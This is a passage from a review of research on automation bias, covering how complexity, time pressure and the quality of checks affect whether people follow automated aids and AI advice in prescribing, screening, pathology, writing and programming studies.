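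The studies in the review reported automation bias in very different ways, and few tested whether errors were significantly more common with the aid than without it. The review also compared tasks from different studies, and these tasks differed in much more than complexity. The review shows that automation bias can occur without other work, but it can't establish how much a more complex check increases the bias.

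Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) varied complexity directly in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*. They gave 120 medical students a simulated prescribing program whose alerts were sometimes wrong. Simple scenarios contained three medicines and six pieces of information about the patient and the prescription, and complex ones contained eight medicines and 17 pieces of information. In some simple scenarios, another task interrupted the students, who had to find and remember three facts and calculate a dose before continuing.

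Neither complexity nor interruptions had a statistically significant effect on automation bias. When the program failed to warn of a dangerous prescription, students missed it in 79% of simple scenarios, with or without an interruption, and in 75% of complex ones. When it wrongly warned against a safe medicine, they left that medicine out in 69% of simple scenarios, 64% of complex ones and 60% of those with an interruption.

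This counts against the idea that any additional demand makes people follow an aid more, but the demands differed from those in the Berlin experiment. The interruption appeared only while a student was already looking at information about a medicine, so it could not discourage them from starting a check. Students had no separate task on which they lost points by taking longer. The complex scenarios may also have been little harder to check than the simple ones, because even without alerts students missed the dangerous prescription about as often in both (48% in complex scenarios and 46% in simple ones). And a student could check a warning about one medicine without looking up the other seven.

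### When people who make errors report less load

In a later analysis of prescribing, *The Effect of Cognitive Load and Task Complexity on Automation Bias in Electronic Prescribing* (2018), Lyell and colleagues found that people who made omission errors reported lower cognitive load than people who didn't. This seems to contradict the usual explanation that overload causes people to miss problems.

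The most likely explanation is that checking is hard work. Suppose two students get the same list of eight medicines. One looks up each medicine and compares it with the patient's allergies, symptoms and other drugs. The other enters the prescriptions and relies on the program to give a warning. The first student finds the error and reports a high load, while the second misses it and reports a low one. The task was the same for both, so the second student's low load is a result of not checking.

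Records of what students looked at support this reading. Lyell, Coiera and Magrabi found that students verified prescriptions less when the program gave alerts, and that when the alerts were wrong, less verification was associated with more errors. But lack of interest in the experiment could have made people both report low load and work carelessly. Or their attention might have drifted because the task demanded too little of them. Comparing people who did and didn't make errors can't separate these causes, because nobody assigned them to work harder or less hard.

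Reported workload therefore isn't a good measure of how much work people have been given. A supervisor who asked staff how hard they were working might get the lowest ratings from those who had stopped checking. Giving them less to do would help only if they had stopped because they were busy. To find out, the supervisor would need to know how much other work they had and how often they looked at the evidence.

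The relationship can also run the other way. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, people used automation and then had to take over the task by hand. Among those with the higher degree of automation, people who reported a heavier workload were less accurate after taking over. An earlier experiment had not found this. Here too, the researchers measured workload but did not vary it. A high rating may come from someone checking carefully or someone struggling to keep up, and the two are likely to make different numbers of errors.

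## How short deadlines change the choice

Besides leaving no time to check the advice, a short deadline can make a person's own judgment worse. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, describe an earlier experiment in which people decided whether two photographs showed the same person. They were right almost 90% of the time after seeing the photographs for two seconds, but only about 60% after a fifth of a second. A face recognition program needs only a fraction of a second, so the same deadline doesn't make it less accurate. The program can therefore be much more accurate than a person under a short deadline, even if it is no more accurate when the person has plenty of time.

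Suppose a person and an automated aid disagree on a yes-or-no question, and their mistakes are unrelated. If no check is possible and a wrong yes is as bad as a wrong no, the person should go with the answer from whichever of them is right more often. The table gives invented figures for someone who is right 90% of the time with enough time and 75% when hurried.

| | Aid is right 85% of the time | Aid is right 65% of the time |
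|---|---|---|
| Enough time, own judgment | 90% correct | 90% correct |
| In a hurry, own judgment | 75% correct | 75% correct |
| In a hurry, following the aid | 85% correct | 65% correct |

With the better aid, this person should use their own judgment when there is time and follow the aid when there isn't. Overreliance then rises steeply under time pressure, because with enough time the person accepts wrong advice only when they happen to make the same mistake, which is 10% of the time, but in a hurry they accept all of it. Yet following the aid prevents ten mistakes in every 100 hurried decisions, so a rise in overreliance under time pressure doesn't prove that people are choosing badly. Following the worse aid causes ten extra mistakes in every 100 hurried decisions.

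### Reliable and unreliable aids

In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, Rice, Keller and colleagues (2009) had people search for targets in a simulated unmanned aircraft task, varying how reliable an automated aid was and how much time people had. People with less time depended on the aid more. This improved overall performance when the aid was highly reliable, but performance under time pressure suffered when the aid was unreliable. Time pressure would probably have lowered performance without an aid too, so bad advice may not account for the whole loss.

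A related experiment by Rice and Keller, described in *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* (Tunstall and Rice, 2013), suggests that some people did better in a hurry because it stopped them from overruling good advice. When people had enough time, they tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than it would have done alone. Under time pressure, they tended to follow the aid and did as well as it or better.

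Tunstall and Rice then varied how hard the targets were to find, and concluded that time pressure helps only when the targets are difficult. People can probably spot an easy target at a glance, so they have less to gain from following the aid.

Time pressure did not improve overall performance in either of the two luggage-screening experiments in *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids* (Rieger and Manzey, 2020). People had either 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect each X-ray image, and they worked alone, with a highly reliable aid or with a less reliable one. In the first experiment, the aid gave its advice before people inspected the image, and time pressure reduced performance with or without an aid. In the second, the advice came after the inspection, and time pressure reduced performance only among people who worked alone. People with an aid mostly did worse than the aid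 alone.

An aid can therefore prevent time pressure from harming people's performance, but time pressure still doesn't improve it. Rieger and Manzey found the same in *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support*, where people searched for letters in a simulated medical image. Time pressure made people worse at detecting the letters when they worked alone, but not when they had a highly reliable aid. People uncovered less of the image when they were in a hurry and when they had the aid, which suggests that they followed its advice without checking it thoroughly. But they did worse than the aid alone at both levels of time pressure, so they must have overruled some correct advice.

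### Why the results differ

In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* (2021), Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey gave 45 people either five or ten seconds to look for guns and knives in each bag. In half of the trials, an aid that was right 85% of the time gave its advice first. They found no evidence that people depended on the aid more when they had less time. They suggest that their results differed from those of Rice's group because the earlier experiments used much tighter limits, which may have left people little choice but to follow the aid. They also point out that their own aid was only moderately reliable and that people were more accurate without it.

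The second reason fits the longer limit better than the shorter one. With ten seconds, people made 90.4% of decisions correctly, so they had good reason to trust their own judgment over the aid. With five seconds, they made 83.7% correctly, slightly fewer than the aid. The aid was also better at distinguishing bags with weapons from bags without, scoring 2.59 on a measure of this ability against their 1.96. The hurried group might therefore have done better by following the aid more often. But the researchers had told them only that it could miss weapons and raise false alarms, so they had no simple way to know that it was now more accurate than they were.

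Moderate reliability can't explain the 2020 results, because one of the aids in those experiments was highly reliable. The remaining possible explanations are how tight the time limits were and how hard the targets were to find. To tell these apart, researchers would have to test the same aid on the same images at several time limits, including very short ones.

The 2021 experiment also shows what people do when they have time to search only part of an image. The researchers put 70% of the weapons in the same quarter of the image. With ten seconds, people found weapons equally often wherever they were. With five seconds, their detection rate was 4.8 percentage points higher for weapons in the usual quarter than for weapons elsewhere. Looking first where weapons are most common is a good way to use limited time, but people then miss more of the weapons elsewhere.

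### Time before and after the advice

A deadline can limit the time a person has before the advice appears, the time afterwards, or both. Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, varied the two separately. People did spatial reasoning and counting tasks, gave a first answer alone, then saw an AI's suggestion and gave a final answer. Limiting the time before the first answer had different effects in different tasks. People were less likely to follow the suggestion when they had less time after seeing it.

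This makes sense if hurried people keep whatever answer they already have. People who have answered alone need time to consider the AI's suggestion and change their minds, while people who see the suggestion first already have an answer to give and need time to find a reason to reject it.

Hua and colleagues limited only the time people had before seeing the advice. They showed 129 people pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds and then removed the photographs. People decided whether the faces matched, saw a simulated recognition system's decision, and answered again. The researchers had told them truthfully that the system was right 92.3% of the time. The system's advice improved accuracy at every time limit, most of all at two seconds.

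The photographs had gone, so nobody could check the advice by looking again. Always accepting it would have made people right 92.3% of the time, but on average they did worse than that at every time limit. Overall, they followed the system too little, although they also followed some of its mistakes. The system made only two mistakes at each time limit, so the experiment is a weak test of whether hurrying makes people miss more of them. An earlier version with easier faces produced a similar pattern, but the effects were not statistically significant. Hua and colleagues suspect that people were already too accurate on their own for the advice to make much difference.

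*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) compared advice shown first with advice shown after the person's own answer. Participants chose medicines for sick aliens by applying a set of rules to the symptoms. The best medicine scored 1, a correct but second-best one 0.5 and a wrong one 0. The AI averaged 0.70. In the second experiment, 316 people each worked for 20 minutes. Half saw two timers, one for the whole session and one that counted down a recommended 60 seconds for each alien.

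| | Average score, no timers / timers | Seconds per alien, no timers / timers | Share of wrong or second-best advice accepted, no timers / timers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.66 / 0.51 | 86 / 44 | – |
| Advice shown first | 0.77 / 0.74 | 76 / 41 | 0.41 / 0.59 |
| Own answer first | 0.79 / 0.76 | 79 / 55 | 0.36 / 0.44 |

With timers on the screen, people who saw the advice first accepted far more bad advice, but their average score barely fell. Timers lowered scores much more when people worked without an AI, from 0.66 to 0.51. The AI scored 0.70, which was only slightly better than unaided people without timers but much better than unaided people with them, so people had more reason to follow it when they were timed.

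They also treated more aliens. At these speeds, someone who saw the advice first would treat about 16 in 20 minutes without timers and about 29 with them. Their total score would rise from about 12 to about 22, but the points they lost through wrong and second-best choices would also rise, from about four to about eight. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much a wrong medicine harms a patient compared with waiting.

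However, the timers didn't reduce the time anyone had. Both groups had 20 minutes, and nobody had to stop after 60 seconds on one alien, so people with timers could have checked the AI's advice as carefully as the others did. If they had considered only the time they really had, the timers should have made little difference. The countdown apparently made each second seem more valuable, or made people think the researchers wanted quick answers.

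The first experiment suggests that this effect can last. Its 159 participants worked in four five-minute blocks, with timers in every other block. Once they had worked with timers, they stayed fast even without them. They may have learned to solve the puzzles faster, but Swaroop and colleagues note that they kept up the pace even if it reduced their accuracy.

### Explanations in a hurry

An explanation can make advice easier to check, but people need time to read it. In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, Tatasciore and Loft studied this with a simulation in which people assigned unmanned vehicles to missions. An aid recommended a vehicle, and people had either 12 or 25 seconds to accept or reject the recommendation. The researchers also varied the aid's transparency, meaning how much it showed about the basis for its advice.

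People used the advice less accurately when the time limit was 13 seconds shorter. Greater transparency helped them use it more accurately overall, but did not reduce the effect of the shorter limit.

Users of AI research tools report a similar problem. In *PaperTrail* (2026), people worked with an AI that answered questions about scholarly papers and linked its claims to evidence. More than half of them mentioned lack of time as an obstacle. One wrote that they "depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint" and spent less time checking. The system was also slow to respond, which left even less time to use the evidence. These are people's own explanations of their behavior, which are weaker evidence than a comparison of different time limits.

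### Experts under time pressure

Most of these experiments used members of the public or students. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, studied 28 pathology experts, most of whom had more than 15 years' experience. The experts estimated what percentage of the cells in 20 tissue images were tumor cells. Two weeks later they saw the same images with an AI's estimates. In each round, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown.

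The researchers measured how much weight each expert gave the AI's advice, from 0 if they ignored it to 1 if they adopted it completely. An expert who moved from 20% to 30% when the AI's answer was 40% gave the advice a weight of 0.5. The average weight was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it, a small but statistically significant difference (p = 0.017).

Part of this difference may come from inconsistency in people's estimates. The measure compares estimates made two weeks apart, and hurried estimates probably vary more over time. The formula ignores whether an estimate moves up or down, so any extra variation can look like a response to the AI.

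A weight of 0.54 is not clearly too high either. Rosbach and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that people should generally give about half the weight to sound, independent advice. In this experiment, roughly half of the AI's estimates were highly accurate and the rest contained substantial errors, so the right weight varied by image.

| Average error in percentage points | No countdown | Countdown |
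|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| With AI | 11.7 | 12.2 |

Even with the countdown, experts using the AI were more accurate on average than they had been alone and unhurried. However, they always used the AI in the second round, so practice may have contributed to the improvement.

Experts also sometimes placed an image correctly above or below a threshold used for DNA testing, then changed to a wrong answer after seeing an incorrect AI estimate. This happened in 19 of 280 estimates (7%) with the countdown and 19 of 280 without it. In these cases, the experts' final estimates were off by an average of 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without it, but this difference is uncertain because each group had only 19 cases. The researchers add that time pressure in clinics usually comes from a large number of cases, not from a countdown on each one.

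In Salatino, Prével and colleagues' *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (2025), 36 military cadets and officers had either four or 15 seconds to decide whether to launch a simulated drone attack. The shorter limit had no reported effect on how often they attacked, with or without an AI's recommendation. Participants felt slightly less responsible for their decisions when they had four seconds (70.8 against 73.3 on a scale from −100 to 100). The researchers analysed how often participants attacked, which doesn't show how often they followed the AI.

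### Deadlines of minutes and hours

In longer tasks, people can do more with an AI than accept or reject one answer. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, asked 393 people to read a set of documents, some less trustworthy than others, and write an essay defending a decision. Participants had either 10 or 30 minutes. Some could use a chatbot from the start, some only near the end, and some not at all.

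With ten minutes, people who had the chatbot from the start wrote better essays than those who began alone, but with 30 minutes they wrote worse ones and remembered less of the documents. The extra 20 minutes greatly improved the essays of people who began alone, but brought little benefit to those who started with the chatbot. A chatbot can therefore help when there is too little time to read everything, but people who use it from the start may not make good use of extra time.

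In *Offloading Score*, Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) gave 40 experienced developers either one hour or four hours to build a web application with any AI tools they liked. They recorded each developer's steps and used a simulation to estimate how many steps the same work would have taken without AI. The offloading score is the share of steps saved, so a developer who took six steps instead of an estimated ten would score 0.4. The average score was 0.451 with the one-hour limit and 0.308 with the four-hour limit (p = 0.018). Developers with less time also reused more of the AI's output directly and had fewer exchanges with it.

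This is limited evidence that deadlines increase reliance, because the researchers assumed they do. They used the two time limits to test their new score, and would have doubted the score if it had been the same under both. The share of AI-written code that developers kept and the mental effort they reported showed no statistically significant difference. The score also doesn't show whether developers accepted more mistakes. Leaving routine steps to an AI can be the best way to finish in an hour, provided the developer still tests the result.

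### When following more is a mistake

Following an aid more under time pressure makes sense when the aid is more accurate than the hurried person and there is no time to check its advice. To recognize when this is so, people need to know how accurate the aid is and how much their own judgment suffers when they hurry. Someone who trained with an aid without time pressure may have learned only how it compares with their unhurried judgment, and may then follow a good aid too little when time is short.

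An aid that is better than a person on average can still be worse in a particular case. A screener who has clearly seen a knife shouldn't accept the aid's "all clear", however short the deadline. Hurried people can do better than both the aid and their own unaided judgment if they keep the answers they are sure of and follow the aid on the rest. In the alien experiment, Swaroop and colleagues divided participants by how much bad advice they accepted, and the half who accepted less scored higher than the AI alone, even with timers. People who accept less bad advice will tend to score higher anyway, but the result also held when the researchers divided people by their behavior in the first half of the session and compared their scores in the second.

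Whether people see advice before or after answering may matter more for those who tend to accept bad advice. In an exploratory analysis of hard puzzles with timers, they scored 55% when they saw the advice first and 70% when they had to answer before seeing it. The others did about equally well either way and were faster when the advice came first, so making everyone answer first would slow some people down for little benefit.

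Following automated advice more often is a mistake when people still have time for a check that is worth making. This can happen when a countdown makes them hurry more than they need to, or when they keep hurrying after the time pressure has ended.

Even when following the advice is the best choice under a deadline, the deadline may be a mistake. In the 2021 luggage experiment, halving the time limit from ten seconds to five reduced correct decisions from 90.4% to 83.7%. If the hurried screeners had followed the aid every time, they would have reached only 85%. The longer limit added an average of only 1.6 seconds per bag to correct decisions, which took 4.8 seconds instead of 3.2.

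## Checks that fail to find the error

Manzey and colleagues gave operators a check that was always right, but other checks can fail. A doctor may open a drug reference and overlook the line that contradicts the computer's advice, or read it and follow the advice anyway.

### Prescribing with a reference one click away

Lyell and colleagues, whose prescribing experiment found no effect of complexity or interruptions, also tested how alerts change the number of errors. They gave 120 students in the last two years of a medical degree nine cases, each with a short patient history and a list of medicines to prescribe. One medicine in each case was dangerous for that patient. A pharmacist rated one of the nine dangers potentially lethal, five serious and three significant. The students had to prescribe everything except medicines they thought were errors.

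In three cases, the program warned of the dangerous medicine and gave no false alerts. In three others, it failed to warn of the dangerous medicine and wrongly warned against a safe one. In the remaining three, the alerts were off, and the researchers told the students so. The students could always open a standard Australian drug reference with one click, and it had enough information to expose every error. The researchers told them to believe the reference if it disagreed with an alert.

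| | Prescribed the dangerous medicine (omission error) | Left out the safe medicine (commission error) |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts off | 49.1% | 7.4% |
| Correct alerts | 8.3% | 5.3% |
| Incorrect alerts | 77.8% | 64.3% |

Correct alerts prevented most omission errors, but students did much worse with incorrect alerts than with none. Every student worked under all three conditions, and the researchers assigned cases to conditions at random, so the alerts caused these differences.

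The researchers had told students that the alerts were "highly accurate, but occasionally have been incorrect", and that they should always double-check. Half of the alerts were false, and the program missed half of the dangerous medicines when it was on. Some students may have checked too little because they believed the claim of high accuracy.

### What the logs recorded

The program recorded which entries in the drug reference each student opened and for how long. In *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors*, Lyell, Coiera and Magrabi (2019) analysed these logs, leaving out the cases with interruptions. Students opened at least one entry in 64.7% of the remaining cases. Thirty-four students opened an entry in every case, and 11 never opened any.

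The table shows how often they opened the entry that would have exposed the error, and how often they made the error anyway.

| | Opened the relevant entry | Made the error after opening it | Made the error without opening it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous medicine, alerts off | 47.1% | 35.4% | 57.5% |
| Dangerous medicine, correct alert | 44.2% | 7.5% | 9.0% |
| Dangerous medicine, no warning from the program | 15.4% | 45.9% | 82.8% |
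| Safe medicine, false alert | 48.9% | 45.9% | 82.8% |

The matching error rates in the last two rows are a coincidence.

When the program was on but gave no warning about the dangerous medicine, students were a third as likely to open its entry as when the alerts were off. They may have taken the lack of a warning as a sign that the medicine was safe. The false alert in the same case may also have contributed, because a student who believed it might have thought the problem was already solved. The experiment can't separate these explanations because the two faults always occurred together.

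Students also spent a smaller share of their time reading the reference when the alerts were on. In cases where they opened at least one entry, the share was 34% with the alerts off, 26.6% with incorrect alerts and 18.2% with correct ones. Correct alerts may have required the least reading because they described the actual problem, so students only had to confirm it.

Students spent 33.6% of their time on the reference in simple cases and 19.5% in complex ones. Complex cases took about twice as long (a median of 5 minutes 25 seconds, against 2 minutes 45 seconds), so this came to roughly a minute per case in both, even though complex cases had eight medicines instead of three. Yet students opened the relevant entry about as often in complex cases, and incorrect alerts caused no more errors. The researchers call this puzzling and suggest that even the simple cases may have been complex enough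 to make students rely on the program.

The researchers controlled the alerts and the complexity, so these effects are experimental. They did not control who opened an entry, so the link between opening the right entry and avoiding an error is only a correlation. Students who opened it may have been more careful, or may already have suspected that medicine. The link between reading time and errors is also only a correlation. Students who avoided omission errors spent 28.4% of their time on the reference, compared with 24.7% for those who made them. When alerts were incorrect, students who avoided commission errors spent 29.7% of their time on it, compared with 23.6% for those who made them. Lyell, Coiera and Magrabi think it very likely that less checking caused more errors. This is plausible, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

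Even if the whole difference were causal, omission errors would have fallen only from 77% to about 46% if every student had opened the relevant entry when the program gave no warning. Students made these errors in 47% of the same kinds of cases with the alerts off, so universal checking would only have offset the harm done by the faulty program.

The logs don't show why so many students opened the right entry and still made the error. An entry describes a medicine in general, so the student has to find the relevant warning and connect it with something in the patient's history. Some may have stopped reading too early or not understood what they read. Students made the error after 35% of such checks even with the alerts off, so some failures had nothing to do with automation. The rate was higher when the program was on but gave no alert, but there were only 37 checks in that condition, so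 the difference could be due to chance. The experiment is therefore much better evidence that alerts reduce how often people check than that they reduce how well people check.

### Looking without seeing

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) studied failed checks that involved simpler evidence in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, which shares its main title with the 2020 luggage-screening paper. In their first experiment, 56 engineering students supervised the simulated life-support system of a space capsule. When a fault occurred, they had to identify the cause and order the right repair while doing two smaller tasks. Forty-two students had an aid that diagnosed the fault, and 14 worked without one. Tank levels, flows and other readings stayed hidden until a student clicked on them, so the researchers knew which ones each student had opened.

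The students had practised for a full session, passed a test on the faults, and knew the aid could be wrong. The aid gave 18 correct diagnoses and then a wrong one, which 18 of the 42 students followed. Of the 14 without an aid, 13 identified the same fault correctly.

Seven of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis had not completed the check. The other 11 had opened every reading needed to show that it was wrong. Students who rejected the diagnosis spent longer on each reading than they had with earlier faults, while those who followed it spent no longer than usual. Students may have spent longer because they had noticed the contradiction, so the others might not have noticed it even if they had looked for longer.

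Researchers call this "looking but not seeing" and compare it to inattentional blindness, in which people miss something in plain view because their attention is elsewhere. *Attention Capture Is Not Detection* (Deng, 2026) cites a well-known example in which 83% of radiologists searching lung scans failed to report a picture of a gorilla inserted into the scan. In Deng's own experiment, 59 people judged whether AI had altered photographs while webcams tracked their eyes. The size of an alteration mainly affected how much people looked at it, while its plausibility mainly affected whether they recognized it as fake. The participants had no automated aid, so people can look at an error without recognizing it even when they aren't relying on automation.

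Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch ran a second experiment with 88 other students to find out what students took in. At the end, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis. As soon as a student accepted or rejected it, the researchers stopped the simulation and asked which readings the student had opened and what those readings had shown. Eleven students had accepted the diagnosis.

| What the student had done | Number of students |
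|---|---|
| Opened only some of the necessary readings | 6 |
| Opened all of them but recalled them incorrectly | 4 |
| Opened all of them, recalled the contradiction and accepted the diagnosis anyway | 1 |

Three of the four who recalled the readings incorrectly said that the nitrogen flow had been normal. It would have been normal if the diagnosis had been right, but it was much lower. Among the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis, only four couldn't recall all the readings they had checked.

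The researchers conclude that these four students went through the steps of a check without paying attention to the results. This fits the lower mental effort that medical students reported when they missed dangerous prescriptions. However, the four students answered the questions after accepting the diagnosis, so some may have seen the low reading and later remembered it as normal because that matched their decision. The evidence also comes from very few people.

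### Degree of automation and experience of failure

The first experiment included three versions of the aid. One gave only a diagnosis, another added a list of actions, and the most automated one also carried out the actions once the student agreed. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch expected more errors with more automation, but students followed the wrong diagnosis about equally often with all three (six, seven and five of 14).

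The degree of automation did affect whether students completed the most laborious checks. Students could confirm the diagnosis of some faults only by adjusting the system and watching what happened. Those with the most automated aid often opened the readings but did not make the adjustments.

Seeing the aid fail had a clearer effect on errors. In the second experiment, half of the students saw the aid make a mistake at the start of the session. Only two of these 44 students accepted the wrong diagnosis at the end, compared with nine of the 44 who had not seen it fail. The researchers had warned both groups that the aid was imperfect, so seeing a failure seems to have reduced errors beyond any effect of the warning.

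How long this protection lasts is less clear. The aid gave some students five correct diagnoses before the final wrong one, and gave others 20. In the shorter sessions, none of the 22 students who had seen an early failure accepted the wrong diagnosis, against six of the 22 who hadn't. In the longer sessions, two who had seen an early failure accepted it, against three who hadn't. These groups are too small to show that the protection faded. Students in the longer sessions who had seen an early failure also kept opening more of the necessary readings (97.4% against 92.0%), even as their trust in the aid recovered.

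### Warnings that produced more clicks

People can also check more without making better decisions. In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) asked 93 people, most of them psychology students, to act as recruiters. For each of two jobs, participants had up to ten minutes to choose five of ten applicants, using a dashboard that showed an AI's ratings. The researchers planted three errors in each set of ratings. The AI overrated two applicants who lacked an essential qualification and underrated one whose academic title it had not recognized.

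The opening page showed only the ratings and a few keywords. Participants could find the errors on a second level, which had pages about each applicant's education, abilities and personality. A third level contained each applicant's answers to a chatbot's questions about personality.

One group read basic instructions. A second group also read that similar systems had made errors and that checking the ratings was essential. A third group read that European data protection law made them responsible for the decision and that they would have to justify it afterwards. The researchers measured checking by the time, clicks and page visits at each level, and decision quality by how many of the five best applicants each person chose.

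| | Basic instructions | Warning about errors | Reminder of responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed second-level pages visited, first job | 8.3 | 15.2 | 10.5 |
| Seconds on chatbot answers, second job | 15 | 32 | 18 |
| Suitable applicants chosen, first job (of 5) | 4.10 | 4.39 | 4.16 |
| Suitable applicants chosen, second job (of 5) | 4.46 | 4.39 | 4.19 |
| Rating of own decisions (1 to 5) | 3.72 | 4.26 | 4.16 |

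People who had read the warning checked more by some measures, but did not choose significantly better applicants. For the second job, they checked significantly more only in the chatbot answers, where they couldn't have found the planted errors. The reminder of responsibility had no significant effect on checking or choices. Kupfer and colleagues suggest that people in the other groups may also have felt responsible, because participants in experiments expect the researchers to evaluate them.

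The warned group also rated their own decisions more highly than the group with basic instructions did. Extra checking may have given them unjustified confidence, but the score partly measured checking itself, because two of its four questions asked whether participants had considered all the information and whether they had accepted the AI's ratings unchecked.

Across all participants, those who spent more time, clicked more or visited more pages on the second level chose more suitable applicants (correlations of 0.28 to 0.49). This is consistent with the result for the warning, because conscientious or able people may both check more and choose better, while a warning may only lead people to open more pages. Every group also averaged more than four out of five, which left little room for improvement, so a harder task might have revealed a benefit.

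### Quicker evidence and missed errors

The kind of evidence people check also affects how many errors they find. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) had 162 people judge answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from three science articles. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw the three passages that best matched the answer, and a third saw an AI's explanation. The researchers largely excluded cases where people hadn't opened the evidence, so the results mainly reflect how well people checked.

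Irons and colleagues report overall accuracy and how often people accepted an answer. We can use these figures to estimate how many wrong answers each group caught and how many correct ones they rejected.

| Evidence | Average time for a correct judgment | Wrong answers caught (estimate) | Correct answers rejected (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 seconds | 74% | 9% |
| Three passages | 33.0 seconds | 81% | 16% |
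| AI explanation | 25.4 seconds | 40% | 2% |

The AI explanation was the quickest to check, but people who used it missed more than half of the wrong answers. Because they accepted almost every correct answer, their overall accuracy was still 80.8%, not significantly lower than the 85.7% for people who had the full article. Groups with similar overall accuracy can therefore differ greatly in how many errors they catch.

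The experiment probably exaggerates the weakness of AI explanations. The researchers instructed the model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones, but told participants that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it was correct. An AI instructed to look for errors might have helped more. Still, the results show that a quicker check can be worse and that people who use it may not notice, since all three groups were about equally confident in their judgments.

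### Counting checks and counting errors found

How much wrong advice people catch by checking depends on how much of it they check and on the share of errors that those checks catch, the q of the cost model:

Share of wrong advice caught by checking = share of wrong advice checked × q

When the prescribing program failed to warn of a dangerous medicine, students opened the relevant entry 15.4% of the time and avoided the error in 54% of those cases. Checking therefore prevented at most about 8% of the possible errors. Students avoided another 15% without opening the entry, for a total of 23%. If everyone who opened the entry had avoided the error, the total would have risen only to 30%, so the bigger problem was that students rarely opened it.

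In the first life-support experiment, the quality of checks was a bigger problem. When the aid's diagnosis was correct, students carried out 93.5% of the steps needed for a full check. When the diagnosis was wrong, 11 students still followed it after completing the check. Even if all 24 students who rejected the diagnosis had also completed the check, 11 of 35 full checks would have failed, so q was at most 0.69. Getting everyone to open every reading would not have prevented those 11 errors, because these students had already done so.

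A log of opened pages shows how often people check, but not whether a student read the nitrogen flow correctly or mistook it for normal. It can also make people's work look safer than it is. Suppose an aid is right 90% of the time and a check catches 54% of its errors without ever rejecting correct advice. If people check all the advice, about 5% of what they accept is still wrong, although the log shows a check every time.

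In the cost model, a low q (the chance that a check finds an error when there is one) makes a check less worthwhile, but people seldom know their own q. Someone whose checks never find an error can't tell whether the aid is always right or the checks are poor. One way to find out is to plant known errors and count how many the person catches. Kupfer and colleagues suggest building such errors into AI systems and telling people when they miss one.

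## Checking in clinics, with chatbots and in programming

In most of the experiments, researchers knew which advice was wrong, and many recorded whether people had checked it. Hospital records and software logs often show only the final response, such as a doctor keeping a prescription despite a warning or a programmer approving a command. To judge that response, someone also has to find out whether the person looked at other evidence and whether the decision was right.

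### Drug alerts

When a doctor enters a prescription, a computer may warn of an allergy, an excessive dose or a dangerous combination of drugs. The doctor can change the prescription or override the alert by prescribing the drug anyway. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of such overrides. The override rate ranged from 46.2% to 96.2% across the studies.

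A doctor may override an alert after reading it, considering the patient's history and concluding that the drug is safe. In the second Berlin experiment, one group of operators had alarms that were false nine times in ten. They checked most of them and were nearly always right, but a log of their final decisions would have shown only an override rate of about 90%.

In many of the studies, pharmacists, doctors or nurses judged whether overrides were appropriate by comparing them with guidelines and the patients' charts. Doctors often explained that they would monitor the patient or that the patient had tolerated the drug before, and the reviewers decided whether such reasons were acceptable. The review reports that 29.4% to 100% of overrides were judged appropriate overall, but the figures are lower for some types of alert, such as those about drug interactions (0% to 95%). The table shows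 results from one of these studies, in which Nanji and colleagues examined alerts about outpatients.

| Type of alert | Share overridden | Share of overrides judged appropriate | Share of all alerts overridden inappropriately (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 77.4% | 92% | 6% |
| Duplicate drug | 28.6% | 82% | 5% |
| Patient's age | 79.0% | 39% | 48% |
| Interaction between drugs | 60.2% | 12% | 53% |
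| Kidney function | 78.0% | 12% | 69% |

Doctors overrode allergy alerts and kidney alerts about equally often, but they were usually right to override the allergy alerts and usually wrong to override the kidney alerts. This may be partly because kidney alerts take more effort to check. A doctor may already know that a patient has taken a drug without a reaction, but may need to find a test result and work out a dose to judge a kidney alert. The override figures can't confirm this because they don't show what the doctors looked at.

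Whether an override is judged appropriate also depends on who is judging and which overrides they see. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* studied 24,849 alerts about drug interactions in primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals. It covers the same years as the study by Nanji and colleagues (2009 to 2011), and the override rate was again about 60%. But reviewers judged 68.2% of the sampled overrides appropriate, compared with 12% in the table. Different samples or different standards could explain the difference. In the 11 studies for which Poly and colleagues report agreement between raters, the raters agreed closely, but different research teams may still have used different standards.

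The sample in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* came from the 62 clinicians who overrode alerts most often, so even frequent overriders can be right most of the time. But of the 158 inappropriate overrides, 28.5% put patients at risk of dangerously low blood pressure and 16.5% at risk of heart damage. Only five of the 23 studies in the review looked at whether patients were actually harmed, and according to Poly and colleagues, all five linked inappropriate overrides to more adverse drug effects. None of the five was an experiment, so differences between the patients may account for some of the link.

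### Alert fatigue and busy shifts

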